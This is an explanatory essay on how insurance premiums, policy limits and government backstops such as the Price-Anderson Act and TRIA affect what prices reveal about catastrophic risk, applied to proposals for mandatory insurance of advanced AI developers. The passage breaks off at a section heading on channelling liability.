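# Government Insurance Backstops and What Private Premiums Reveal About Catastrophic Risk: Price-Anderson, TRIA and AI Liability

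## Premiums, tail risk and government backstops

In liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and agrees to pay the damages that a policyholder comes to owe other people, usually along with the legal costs. To set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how often the policyholder will cause harm and how much the harm will cost. The premium is therefore also evidence about the risk, from someone who stands to lose money by misjudging it. This evidence adds little for car accidents or house fires, where accident records are a better guide, but it would be useful for rare catastrophes, which leave few records or none.

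In the United States, the government has intervened in the insurance markets for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and in both a statute protects private insurers from the worst losses. Several proposals for insuring the developers of advanced AI would do the same. If insurers never pay for the worst outcomes, their prices may not carry any information about those outcomes.

### What a premium pays for

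A chemical plant might have, each year, a 2% chance of an accident that costs its neighbours $10 million and a 0.1% chance of one that costs them $1 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives $200,000 and $1 million, so the plant's expected harm is $1.2 million a year. The billion-dollar accident is part of the tail, which is the set of rare, very large losses. Although it will most likely never happen, it accounts for five sixths of the expected harm.

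Suppose the owner buys a policy with a limit of $100 million, the most the insurer will pay. The insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year for the small accident and $100,000 (0.1% of $100 million) for the large one, or $300,000 in total. It will charge more than that to cover expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty, and this extra amount is called the loading. With a loading of $150,000, the owner pays a premium of $450,000.

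Real premiums depend on more factors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance co-written by several insurers and brokers, gives a schematic formula. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts for the system and its sector, adds a loading for the chance that one cause hits many policyholders at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin.

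For rare and poorly understood risks, the loading (the part of the premium above the expected payout) can be much larger than the expected payout itself. This is partly because insurers must hold funds beyond the claims they expect, and regulators typically size those funds to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, consider bonds whose buyers would lose their money in an AI catastrophe. They estimate that investors would want 10% to 14% a year on the sum at risk, against an expected loss of 2%. On those figures, at least four fifths of the price is loading, but an outsider who saw only the price would have to guess how much of it reflected expected loss.

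An insurer can buy insurance of its own, called reinsurance, to cover part of what it may have to pay. The plant's insurer might keep the first $25 million of any loss and pay a reinsurer to take the next $75 million. Each band is called a layer, and the loss at which a layer begins to pay is its attachment point, which is $25 million for the reinsurer. The reinsurer would therefore pay nothing for the small accident. The two companies could instead agree that the reinsurer pays a fixed percentage of every loss, called a proportional share. With a 75% share, it would pay $7.5 million of the small accident's $10 million loss.

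### Who pays the next dollar

After the billion-dollar accident, the insurer and the reinsurer together pay $100 million. The law decides who pays the dollar after that.

Suppose an accident at a facility causes $1 billion in damage and the owner's insurance policy covers $100 million. Without a special statute, the owner owes the rest. If it has $300 million in assets, it pays until they run out, and the victims absorb the last $600 million. A liability cap is a statutory maximum on what the responsible party owes. With a cap of $100 million, the owner owes nothing beyond what the policy covers, and the victims bear the other $900 million unless someone chooses to help them.

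A backstop is a government commitment to bear losses above what private parties pay. A liability cap alone is not a backstop, because it limits what the firm owes without committing the government to pay the rest. The government can provide a backstop as a reinsurer. For example, an insurer sells a nuclear plant a $1 billion policy, and the Treasury repays the insurer for everything above $100 million. The government can also promise an indemnity and reimburse the plant's owner directly. The taxpayer's bill is the same, but the government deals with the owner instead of the insurer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, prefers indemnity for AI because, without insurers in the middle, the government can act directly on the incentives of the firms that create the risk.

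| Who bears the $1 billion accident ($ million) | Insurer and reinsurer | Owner | Taxpayer | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no backstop | 100 | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| Liability cap at $100 million | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Government reinsurance above $100 million | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Government indemnity above $100 million | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The insurers' column is the same in every row, so if the government charges nothing for its share of the coverage, a premium of about $450,000 is enough in all four cases. It would still be enough if the large accident cost $10 billion.

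The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents in two layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively covers roughly the next $13 billion through retrospective premiums, which are due only after an accident. The Act caps liability at the combined total of the two layers and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and makes the federal government their reinsurer. In an extreme attack, each insurer pays its losses up to a deductible, and the government pays most of the rest. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that if total insured losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later policyholders,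 a process called recoupment.

### Firms that cannot pay

The plant's owner in the first row of the table is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it could be liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a reactor that could cause billions in losses, because it expects to pay no more than $100 million of them. It may also spend too little on safety once the reactor is running.

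A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause has little reason to insure voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on the $70,000 they could not have paid anyway. In the formal model, an injurer in this position who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and one who dislikes risk buys none if their wealth is below a certain level.

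*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) illustrates the standard economic argument for compulsory insurance with a simple example. A person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law leads them to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a fair premium of $5,000 and so bear half of the expected harm instead of a tenth. Cutting the probability of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then saves them $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

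That last step works only if the insurer can see the precautions. Otherwise, compulsory cover produces moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's 1986 model, injurers take no care at all if they must buy full cover from insurers who cannot observe their care.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that a large company is judgment-proof only against very large losses, but those are the losses at issue with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A firm also has less incentive to prevent a disaster if it expects the government to bail it out afterwards. An insurance mandate would make such firms pay for some of the risk in advance through annual premiums, which outsiders might also use to gauge the risk.

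### The case for reading premiums as risk estimates

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, but their own risk estimates are unreliable because they are competing for a very large market and face no immediate penalty for reporting too low a risk. Outside auditors do not fully solve this problem if developers choose them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes this objection to schemes in which the state licenses private verification bodies and developers pick among them. Weil would require liability insurance instead, so that the people assessing the risk have their own capital at stake. An insurer that underestimates the risk eventually pays for the error in claims, and one that overestimates it loses customers if it has competitors.

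The developer most willing to press ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurance offsets this by turning a very uncertain future cost into a certain present one. Insurers also tend to charge extra for uncertainty, probably because the insurer with the most optimistic estimate would otherwise win the business at too low a premium.

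Some proposals would use underwriters' judgment without having them sell insurance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a procedure for reasoning about unprecedented events, in which one group writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters, working independently of that group, estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. This may well be useful, but the underwriters lose no money if their estimates are wrong, and the risk of losing money is the reason to trust premiums.

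Even real money disciplines slowly when the loss is rare. An insurer that forgot the plant's billion-dollar accident altogether would have about a 95% chance of going fifty years without finding out. In the meantime it could undercut more careful competitors, and critics of insurance as a form of regulation do accuse insurers of underpricing risk to gain market share. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers price catastrophes rather well when they cover them knowingly, and offers early nuclear insurance as the main exhibit. (Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance business, which is no reason to dismiss the claim but some reason to check it.)

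Trout and colleagues find that most insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, currently comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The insurers would have to pay many of those claims but have not priced them.

### The argument

The doubt about backstops can now be put as an argument in five steps.

1. Premiums carry information about the losses that insurers bear.
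2. A backstop or a liability cap removes the tail from those losses.
3. Without the backstop, insurers would have priced the tail.
4. Mandatory AI insurance would need a backstop.
5. So the premiums for mandatory AI insurance would carry little information about the worst outcomes.

Premise 1 is reasonable for losses that insurers have deliberately taken on, if one can estimate the loading reasonably well. Premise 2 follows almost by arithmetic in the plant example, where the government covers everything above $100 million. It would fail if the government covered only a proportional share, because insurers would then bear part of every loss, including the largest.

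Premise 4 depends on how much cover the law demands. A mandate for $100 million of insurance needs no help from the Treasury, but one meant to cover catastrophes probably does. A classic condition of insurability is that the largest possible loss is limited, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes it in the six-part test it applies to AI. Trout and colleagues treat events above about $50 billion as all but uninsurable in conventional private markets. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to prepare a layered backstop, modeled on Price-Anderson, for correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

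Premise 3 is the least obvious of the four because it concerns a market that does not exist. A backstop can remove a private price only if there would have been one without it. In the first row of the table the government does nothing, yet the premium still leaves out nine tenths of the large accident because the policy stops at $100 million. Perhaps no insurer would sell the plant a higher limit, or perhaps the owner would not buy one because it has too few assets to pay a larger judgment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they restricted terrorism cover or left the market, and the federal programme began only afterwards. A refusal to sell cover may still be evidence about the risk. Reti and Weil suggest that if AI catastrophe bonds failed to find buyers at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators assume, although investors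 who had no idea of the risk would also stay away.

The conclusion could be true even if premise 3 were false, since premiums that exclude the tail provide no information about it, whatever the reason for the exclusion. Premise 3 determines whether the backstop is responsible. If insurers would have priced the worst outcomes without it, the public loses that information in exchange for the government's promise. If they would have refused the business or capped their policies anyway, abolishing the backstop would take away victims' compensation without producing a price for those outcomes.

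## What a premium can reveal when losses are capped

How much a cap hides depends on how a premium relates to the chances of losses of different sizes. This relation is exact for the insurer's expected payout, but the loading complicates it. Until the discussion of loading below, "price" therefore means expected payout alone.

### The price of a layer

The chemical plant's reinsurer covers the layer from $25 million to $100 million. Imagine cutting that layer into 75 million slices of one dollar each. The slice at $40 million pays its dollar if the loss exceeds $40 million and pays nothing otherwise. Its expected payout, in dollars, is therefore just the probability that the loss exceeds $40 million. Adding up all the slices gives the expected payout on the layer. As the slices get thinner the sum becomes an integral, so for a loss X and any layer from a to b,

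expected payout = ∫ₐᵇ P(X > x) dx

Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, builds a theory of insurance pricing on this formula, which follows from the definition of expected value. The layer pays X − a if the loss falls within it and b − a if the loss exceeds b. Major and Mildenhall (2020), in *Pricing and Capital Allocation for Multiline Insurance Firms With Finite Assets*, add the expected values of these two parts and integrate by parts to get the integral above. On a graph of the probability of exceeding each loss size, the expected payout is the area under the curve between a and b. Lee, in *The Mathematics of Excess of Loss Coverages and Retrospective Rating*, uses pictures of this kind in place of heavy algebra.

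The probability that the plant's losses exceed any given amount below $10 million is 2.1%, because either accident would exceed it. For amounts from $10 million up to $1 billion, the probability is 0.1%. The reinsurer's expected payout is therefore 0.1% of $75 million, or $75,000. The insurer's expected payout on its own layer, the first $25 million, is $225,000, and the two add up to the $300,000 expected payout on the whole policy.

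Nothing above b appears in the formula. Once the loss passes $100 million, the reinsurer owes the full $75 million layer, whether the final bill is $101 million or $1 trillion. The reinsurer has to estimate how likely the loss is to exceed $100 million, but it has no financial reason to estimate by how much.

### Two developers

Suppose AI developer A has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Developer B has a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion loss. B's expected harm is $509 million a year, about 51 times A's $10 million. If each buys a policy with a $1 billion limit, both policies have an expected payout of $10 million a year, because each developer has a 1% yearly chance of using up the limit.

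Now let the government take 80% of every loss, however small or large, and leave 20% to the insurer. The insurer's expected payout is $2 million for A and $101.8 million for B. Each figure is a fifth of the developer's expected harm, so an outsider can multiply by five and recover the original numbers. The government bears most of the cost in both arrangements if the $500 billion accident happens and it has promised to cover everything above the private limit. The arrangements differ in which part of the loss they leave in private hands. Excess cover, which starts paying at an attachment point, takes the tail away from the insurer altogether, while a proportional share leaves the insurer with a scaled-down copy of the whole distribution. (TRIA combines the two, since insurers keep a percentage of their losses above the deductible.)

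| Expected private payout per year ($ million) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss | 10 | 509 |
| First $1 billion | 10 | 10 |
| First $10 billion | 10 | 19 |
| 20% of every loss | 2 | 101.8 |
| 20% of every loss, from an insurer with $10 billion | 2 | 11.8 |

The third row shows that a higher limit helps somewhat. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion adds nothing to A's price and $9 million to B's, so the two developers no longer look alike. But B's price would be the same if its worst accident cost $10 billion instead of $500 billion.

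The last row shows that the premium for a proportional share can understate expected harm when the insurer cannot pay its full share. A 20% share of a $500 billion accident is $100 billion, which an insurer with $10 billion cannot pay. If the insurer prices only what it could pay, B's price falls from $101.8 million to $11.8 million, and an outsider who multiplied that price by five would estimate B's expected harm at $59 million.

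### Caps that no government imposes

That last case involves no statute. Major and Mildenhall write the price of cover from an insurer with limited assets as an integral from zero to the amount of those assets. Insolvency therefore works like an unwritten policy limit. A judgment-proof policyholder has a similar effect on the demand side, because it wants less cover.

An ordinary policy limit states the amount above which the premium doesn't reflect losses, whereas an exclusion removes a cause of loss entirely. If a policy excludes failures of critical infrastructure, its premium contains no estimate of them, even of small ones that fall well inside the limit. Trout thinks insurers are almost certain to exclude catastrophic AI risks wherever the rules allow it, and finds that existing policies fall far short of covering such risks because of their low limits and their exclusions.

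### What gets through

The premium for a capped policy still reflects how likely an accident is. If A's chance of a $1 billion accident rose from 1% to 2%, the price of its policy would double with or without a cap. The insurer also has to count the chance of a $500 billion accident, because that would use up the $1 billion limit, but it can ignore the losses above the limit. If A kept its 1% chance of a $1 billion accident and acquired an additional 0.1% chance of a $500 billion one, the price of its $1 billion policy would rise by 10%, from $10 million to $11 million, while A's expected harm would grow 51-fold.

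The price also puts an upper bound on the chance that a loss reaches the limit. Dividing a layer's expected payout by its width gives the average probability of passing a point inside the layer. That probability can only fall as the loss grows, so the chance of passing the top cannot be higher than the average. The bound still holds if the full premium, with its unknown loading, is used instead of the expected payout, as long as the insurer has not underpriced the risk. The plant's owner pays $450,000 for $100 million of cover, so an outsider could conclude that the yearly chance of a loss above $100 million is at most 0.45% (the true figure is 0.1%).

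A ceiling like this could be quite useful to a regulator who had no other estimate. But it provides no information about the expected loss above the limit, because even a very unlikely loss could be of any size.

### Extrapolating from priced layers

Estimating losses above the priced layers requires assuming a shape for the tail. Suppose a firm has cover up to $1 billion in two layers, and an outsider has worked out that the expected payouts are $2 million a year for the layer from $10 million to $100 million and $1 million a year for the layer from $100 million to $1 billion. Without any assumption about the tail's shape, these figures imply that the annual chance of a loss above $1 billion is at most 0.11%.

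The usual choice in reinsurance is the Pareto distribution. It gives the probability of exceeding a large amount x from the probability of exceeding a smaller amount d:

P(X > x) = P(X > d) × (d/x)^α

The parameter α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if α is 2, they are a hundred times as rare. Fackler's *Reinventing Pareto* gives a formula for the ratio between the expected payouts on any two layers under this distribution. When the upper layer starts and ends at ten times the amounts of the lower one, the ratio is 10^(1−α). Here the ratio is one half, so α is about 1.30.

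Each further tenfold layer has half the expected payout of the one below it. The layer from $1 billion to $10 billion has an expected payout of $500,000 a year, the next has $250,000, and the total for all layers above $1 billion is $1 million a year. Some estimates of the subsidy to nuclear power rely on this kind of extrapolation.

However, other curves fit the same two prices. A common alternative, the generalized Pareto distribution, adds a constant λ to both loss amounts in the formula, so the ratio becomes (d + λ)/(x + λ). Two layers are enough to determine the one parameter of a Pareto tail, but *Three-layer problems and the GPD* (Fackler, 2019) shows that the generalized version needs three layers. With only two, the outsider has to choose a value of α and then solve for λ. All three curves in the table reproduce the $2 million and $1 million prices exactly.

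| Expected yearly loss under each curve | $1 billion to $10 billion | $100 billion to $1 trillion | Everything above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, α = 1.1 | $770,000 | $485,000 | $3.7 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.30 | $500,000 | $125,000 | $1 million |
| Generalized Pareto, α = 2 | $142,000 | $1,500 | $160,000 |

The estimates for everything above $1 billion differ by a factor of more than 20, and those for the layer from $100 billion to $1 trillion differ by a factor of more than 300. A price for the first layer above $1 billion, which runs to $10 billion, would be enough to choose among the three curves. This is a reason to extend private cover as high as possible.

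Experience with ordinary insurance favours the thinner tails. In *Reinventing Pareto*, Fackler reports that the Pareto distribution often seems somewhat too heavy for very large losses, and notes that real losses must have an upper bound, even if it is a few hundred times the world's yearly output. According to a well-known theorem, the tail of a distribution above a high enough threshold looks like a generalized Pareto. But Fackler passes on a warning from Paul Embrechts, a specialist in the mathematics of extremes, that the approximation can improve extremely slowly as the threshold rises, perhaps too slowly to matter in practice. Fackler advises that a Pareto curve that fits losses between €1 million and €20 million is fine for pricing layers in that range, even if it doesn't fit larger losses.

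For established kinds of insurance, actuaries can at least compare α with typical values from similar business, but a new technology has no such benchmark. More fundamentally, any method that starts from the prices of layers up to $1 billion must give the same answer for developers A and B, because those prices are identical. Extrapolation assumes that the largest accidents are bigger versions of the ones insurers have priced. It fails if they are a different kind of accident, as many people who worry about AI catastrophes believe they would be.

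### Loading

These formulas require the outsider to know the expected payouts. In practice the outsider sees premiums, and has to guess the loading before using any of the formulas.

The loading is the biggest problem in the highest layers, where the information would be most valuable. Wang argues that a higher layer should carry a higher percentage loading, and notes that for extremely high layers the loading makes up most of the premium. Reinsurers also tend to charge a minimum price per dollar of cover, even when the expected payout is close to zero.

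In Wang's theory, insurers price each thin slice of a layer as if a payout were more likely than it is. In the simplest version, the insurer raises the true probability to a power below one. With a power of two thirds, the insurer prices a one-in-a-thousand chance as one in a hundred, ten times the expected payout, and a one-in-a-million chance as one in ten thousand, a hundred times the expected payout. Even so, for the AI catastrophe bonds with a 2% expected loss, the rule would give about 7% a year, well below the 10% to 14% that Reti and Weil estimate.

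A loading of this form makes extrapolation especially unreliable, because it makes a thinner Pareto tail look exactly like a fatter one. Suppose the $2 million and $1 million in the earlier example were full premiums. An outsider who ignored the loading would get an α of 1.30 and an expected loss of $1 million a year above $1 billion. If the insurer had used the two-thirds rule, the true α would be 1.95 and the expected loss above $1 billion only about $5,500 a year. It is impossible to tell from the premiums alone which α is right, even though no cap obscures losses within those two layers.

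The same difficulty arises with AI insurance. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that a few might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. If the AI prices included no loading, they would imply a 6% to 10% yearly chance that losses exceed a given amount, averaged over all amounts up to the limit. Presumably much of the price is loading for a risk that insurers do not understand.

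Major and Mildenhall attribute the loading partly to investors' dislike of risks whose probabilities are uncertain, so a large loading is some evidence that the people pricing the risk are unsure of it. Comparisons between premiums are also more reliable than their absolute levels. If one insurer applies the same pricing rule to two developers and charges one of them three times as much for the same layer, it probably believes that developer is more likely to cause losses of that size. The comparison still covers only losses inside the layer, because under Wang's rule the premium, including the loading, does not depend on how far losses could exceed the limit.

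### Lost information and lost incentives

A statutory cap on liability can both hide the risk and make firms careless. Critics often raise these problems together, but an arrangement can have either one without the other.

Suppose developer B could eliminate its 0.1% chance of a $500 billion accident by installing a containment system that costs $5 million a year. The system would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it would be well worth its cost to society. But if liability is capped at $1 billion and the insurer can see the system, installing it lowers B's expected payout only from $10 million to $9 million. B would save $1 million a year in premium, which is less than the system costs, so it has no financial reason to install it.

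Now suppose there is no cap and B has $600 billion in assets, but it buys the same $1 billion policy. The premium is still $10 million, the same as A's, so outsiders still can't infer B's tail risk from it. But B now has a strong incentive to prevent the large accident, because it would have to pay $499 billion of the loss itself.

The 80% government share has roughly the opposite effect. It preserves all the information in the premium, and it gives B ample reason to install the containment system, which would cut its premium by $100 million. But if the government charges nothing for its share, a developer's premium falls by only a fifth of the expected harm it prevents, which can make smaller precautions unprofitable. Suppose A could halve its risk of a $1 billion accident for $2 million a year. This would cut A's premium by $5 million under the cap, so A would go ahead, but by only $1 million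 under the 80% share, so it would not.

Premiums can also be informative about an industry's risk while giving individual firms little incentive to reduce it. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can often verify easily, with how well a utility trains its reactor operators, which an insurer may be unable to judge. An insurer might have a good estimate of the risk from poorly trained operators across all utilities and charge each utility for it, but one that trained its operators better would still pay the same premium.

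The liability rule matters too. The examples above assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care the law requires owes nothing. Shavell's 1986 model shows that this makes limited liability less damaging to incentives. If the law required B's containment system, B would pay $5 million a year to escape its entire expected liability of $10 million, and would install the system despite the cap. But in the same model nobody buys liability insurance under a negligence rule, because firms that take due care have nothing to insure. The incentive survives, and there is no premium left to read. (The real standard may also ask for too little. Trout notes that courts in practice compare a firm's conduct with what its industry already does.)

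When a policy has a low limit, its premium does not reflect how large losses above that limit could be. Requiring a higher limit would make the premium more informative, if insurers were willing to sell the coverage. It would also strengthen a judgment-proof firm's incentive to take precautions, provided its insurer can observe them. If the insurer cannot observe precautions, a higher limit could weaken the incentive for a firm rich enough to pay for the damage itself.

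## How Price-Anderson divides nuclear losses

The US government had a monopoly on nuclear energy until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors. Utilities hesitated because a bad accident could lead to claims far larger than any insurance they could buy. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would stay out of the business unless it limited their liability.

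Insurers were wary too, because they had almost no accident record to work from and very few reactors over which to spread the risk. In 1956 they formed a pool, in which many companies each took a share of every policy, and offered coverage of up to $60 million. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, according to a draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), the form on which the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the draft. The utilities still wanted protection above $60 million.

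### The original federal indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, required operators of large reactors to carry $60 million of insurance, and the government indemnified them for the next $500 million. The Act also capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, the sum of the two.

The government charged an annual fee for the indemnity, still listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, of $30 for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, the heat a reactor can produce. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, a common size for a large plant, would have paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of indemnity, or 0.018% of the amount covered. If the fee were a fair premium, equal to the government's expected loss, the yearly chance of losses passing a given point in the government's layer would average about 1 in 5,600.

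The government's indemnity fee for an ordinary commercial reactor carried almost no information about risk. The fee was proportional to size, so the operator of a reactor half as large would have paid half as much for the same $500 million of indemnity. Operators of two equally large reactors would have paid the same even if one reactor had an inferior design, a badly trained crew and a city next door. Size has some bearing on risk, since a larger reactor contains more radioactive material, but the fee reflected nothing else about the hazard. The NRC may lower the fee as private cover rises above $60 million, but only because the government's indemnity is then smaller. For a separate class of licences, which includes those of some university reactors, the NRC may also consider the site and the hazard.

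### How the federal share disappeared

Congress expected private money to eventually replace the government's indemnity. Under a 1965 amendment, each dollar of required private cover above $60 million reduced the indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which operators of large reactors owe after an accident. The maximum was $5 million per reactor, so each new reactor reduced the government's share by another $5 million. Chief Justice Warren Burger described the division as it stood in 1978 in his opinion upholding the Act.

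| Who would have paid a $560 million loss ($ million) | Private insurers | Reactor operators | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 0 | 500 |
| 1978 | 140 | 315 | 105 |
| November 1982 | 160 | 400 | 0 |

When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the private money reached $560 million and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended. The liability cap has risen with the private money since then. Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC must adjust that maximum for inflation at least every five years.

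### The layers today

The operator of a large reactor (one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity) must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. The NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised the limit from $450 million to $500 million per site. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells all of this insurance. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

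Insurers with money at stake do set a price for this layer in advance, although they rely on judgment because there have been too few accidents for actuarial methods. It isn't quite a market price, because ANI has no competitors for this business and the law requires operators to have the cover. The nuclear industry also insures part of the layer itself. In 2019 ANI's members kept 66% of the exposure under each policy and passed 27.1% to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's own mutual insurer.

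The private limit has not kept up with inflation. The draft that Hanson approved puts the original $60 million at $546 million in 2019 dollars, which is more than today's limit of $500 million. Today's limit reflects how much insurers are willing to risk with the rest of the statute in place, not a choice by Congress.

If an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, reactor by reactor, up to a maximum. The NRC (2023) set that maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, of which an operator pays no more than $24,714,000 in any one year. If claims and legal costs exceed even this layer, each operator owes a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. In July 2025 the arrangement covered 95 reactors, 94 of them operating and one, at San Onofre in California, shut down but still in the pool. The total is therefore:

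- private insurance: $0.50 billion
- retrospective premiums: 95 × $158.026 million = $15.01 billion
- surcharge: 95 × $7.901 million = $0.75 billion
- total: $16.26 billion

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the same total, rounded to $16.3 billion. Many accounts still use a figure of about $13 billion for the operators' layer, which predates the 2023 inflation adjustment.

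Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor causes $10 billion in damage. ANI's members pay $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, over a little more than four years. The operator responsible pays the same amount per reactor as the others. If it owns only that reactor, it bears 1% of the damage to the public, which gives it a weak incentive to take care, though its competitors have a reason to watch how it runs the plant.

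Nobody sets a price for this layer in advance. The amount operators owe after an accident depends on the size of the loss and the number of reactors in the pool. A reactor's safety record does not affect the amount owed. The number of reactors depends partly on a legal definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor and owe at most $165.9 million with the surcharge, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors.

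The government has a limited role in this layer as a lender and guarantor. The yearly ceiling limits the operators' combined payments to about $2.3 billion, so collecting the whole layer would take more than six years. If victims' claims come in faster, the NRC must ask Congress for the money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury, and the operators repay it with interest. If an operator cannot pay, the NRC must make sure that the pool still gets its money, and it can take a lien on the plant in return. Taxpayers therefore carry some of the risk that operators default, but not the loss itself.

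| Damage to the public from one accident at a large reactor | Who pays | Price set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | ANI's member insurers and their reinsurers | Yes, about $1.1 million a year for a one-reactor site |
| Next $15.0 billion | Operators of all large reactors | None |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same operators, through the surcharge | None |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | None |

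### Losses above the cap

No US nuclear accident has caused losses close to those in the last row. The most expensive, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, or about half of the private cover then in force.

A worse accident could exceed the cap, though. When operators apply to renew their licences, they submit studies that model severe accidents, and the draft report to Congress collected the worst case from a number of these. The estimated economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. At the top of that range, insurers and operators would pay about $16 billion and leave some $40 billion uncovered. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan cost more still. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of over $90 billion in damages to the public, while the draft report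 gives total damages of more than $200 billion. (Fukushima involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums.)

Above $16.3 billion, the liability cap protects operators of large reactors. They do not owe damages beyond the cap, so the government has nothing to reimburse. The U.S. Code limits the NRC's indemnity to licensees that must carry less than $560 million of financial protection, and large reactors passed that threshold in 1982. Yet people often describe Price-Anderson as having a third layer in which the federal government pays whatever industry does not, and even the Congressional Research Service writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor licensees against damage awards above the limit.

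If damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to "thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide victims with "full and prompt compensation". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. No fund exists for this purpose, and Congress would have to pass new legislation to create one. The draft report describes the commitment as neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee.

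Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the Act gives the President 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess damage, possible sources of funds and at least one compensation plan. A plan counts as approved only if the Senate passes a resolution within 60 days of continuous session. Meanwhile, the court must approve any payments beyond 15% of the cap and reserve some of the money already available for injuries, such as cancers, that may take years to appear.

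Congress might well pay for all losses above the cap, since refusing to help the victims of a nuclear disaster would be politically very difficult. Or it might make the industry pay, because the Act expressly allows it to levy a new charge on reactor operators. If it did neither, the victims would bear the loss. The Act requires an official estimate of these losses only after an accident. Before then, no insurer or government agency has to price them.

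### Reactors that still have federal indemnity

The original indemnity still applies to small reactors and some other licensees. All of today's commercial power reactors are above 100 megawatts, so it mainly covers research and university reactors, but it could apply to power plants again if new designs are small enough.

| Type of reactor | Private cover required | Federal indemnity |
|---|---|---|
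| Power reactor under 100 electric megawatts | $4.5 million to $74 million | The next $486 million to $500 million |
| Reactor under 10 thermal megawatts | $1 million to $2.5 million | The next $500 million |
| Reactor at a non-profit educational institution | None | Up to $500 million, for liability above $250,000 |
| Reactor licensed to a federal agency | None | The first $500 million |

NuScale, for example, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Under current rules, one private policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the government would indemnify the operator for the next $486 million. The operator would pay no retrospective premiums, and liability would be capped at $560 million, about a thirtieth of the limit for a large reactor. In these cases the government does set a price in advance, but it is still based on the $30 fee, with a minimum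 of $100 a year.

Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities have a much larger indemnity, worth $16.6 billion per accident since 2023. The department can indemnify them for their entire liability, so taxpayers could pay from the first dollar. The department can also fine contractors for breaking safety rules, which gives them a financial reason to take care even without a premium.

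### Channelling liability to the operator

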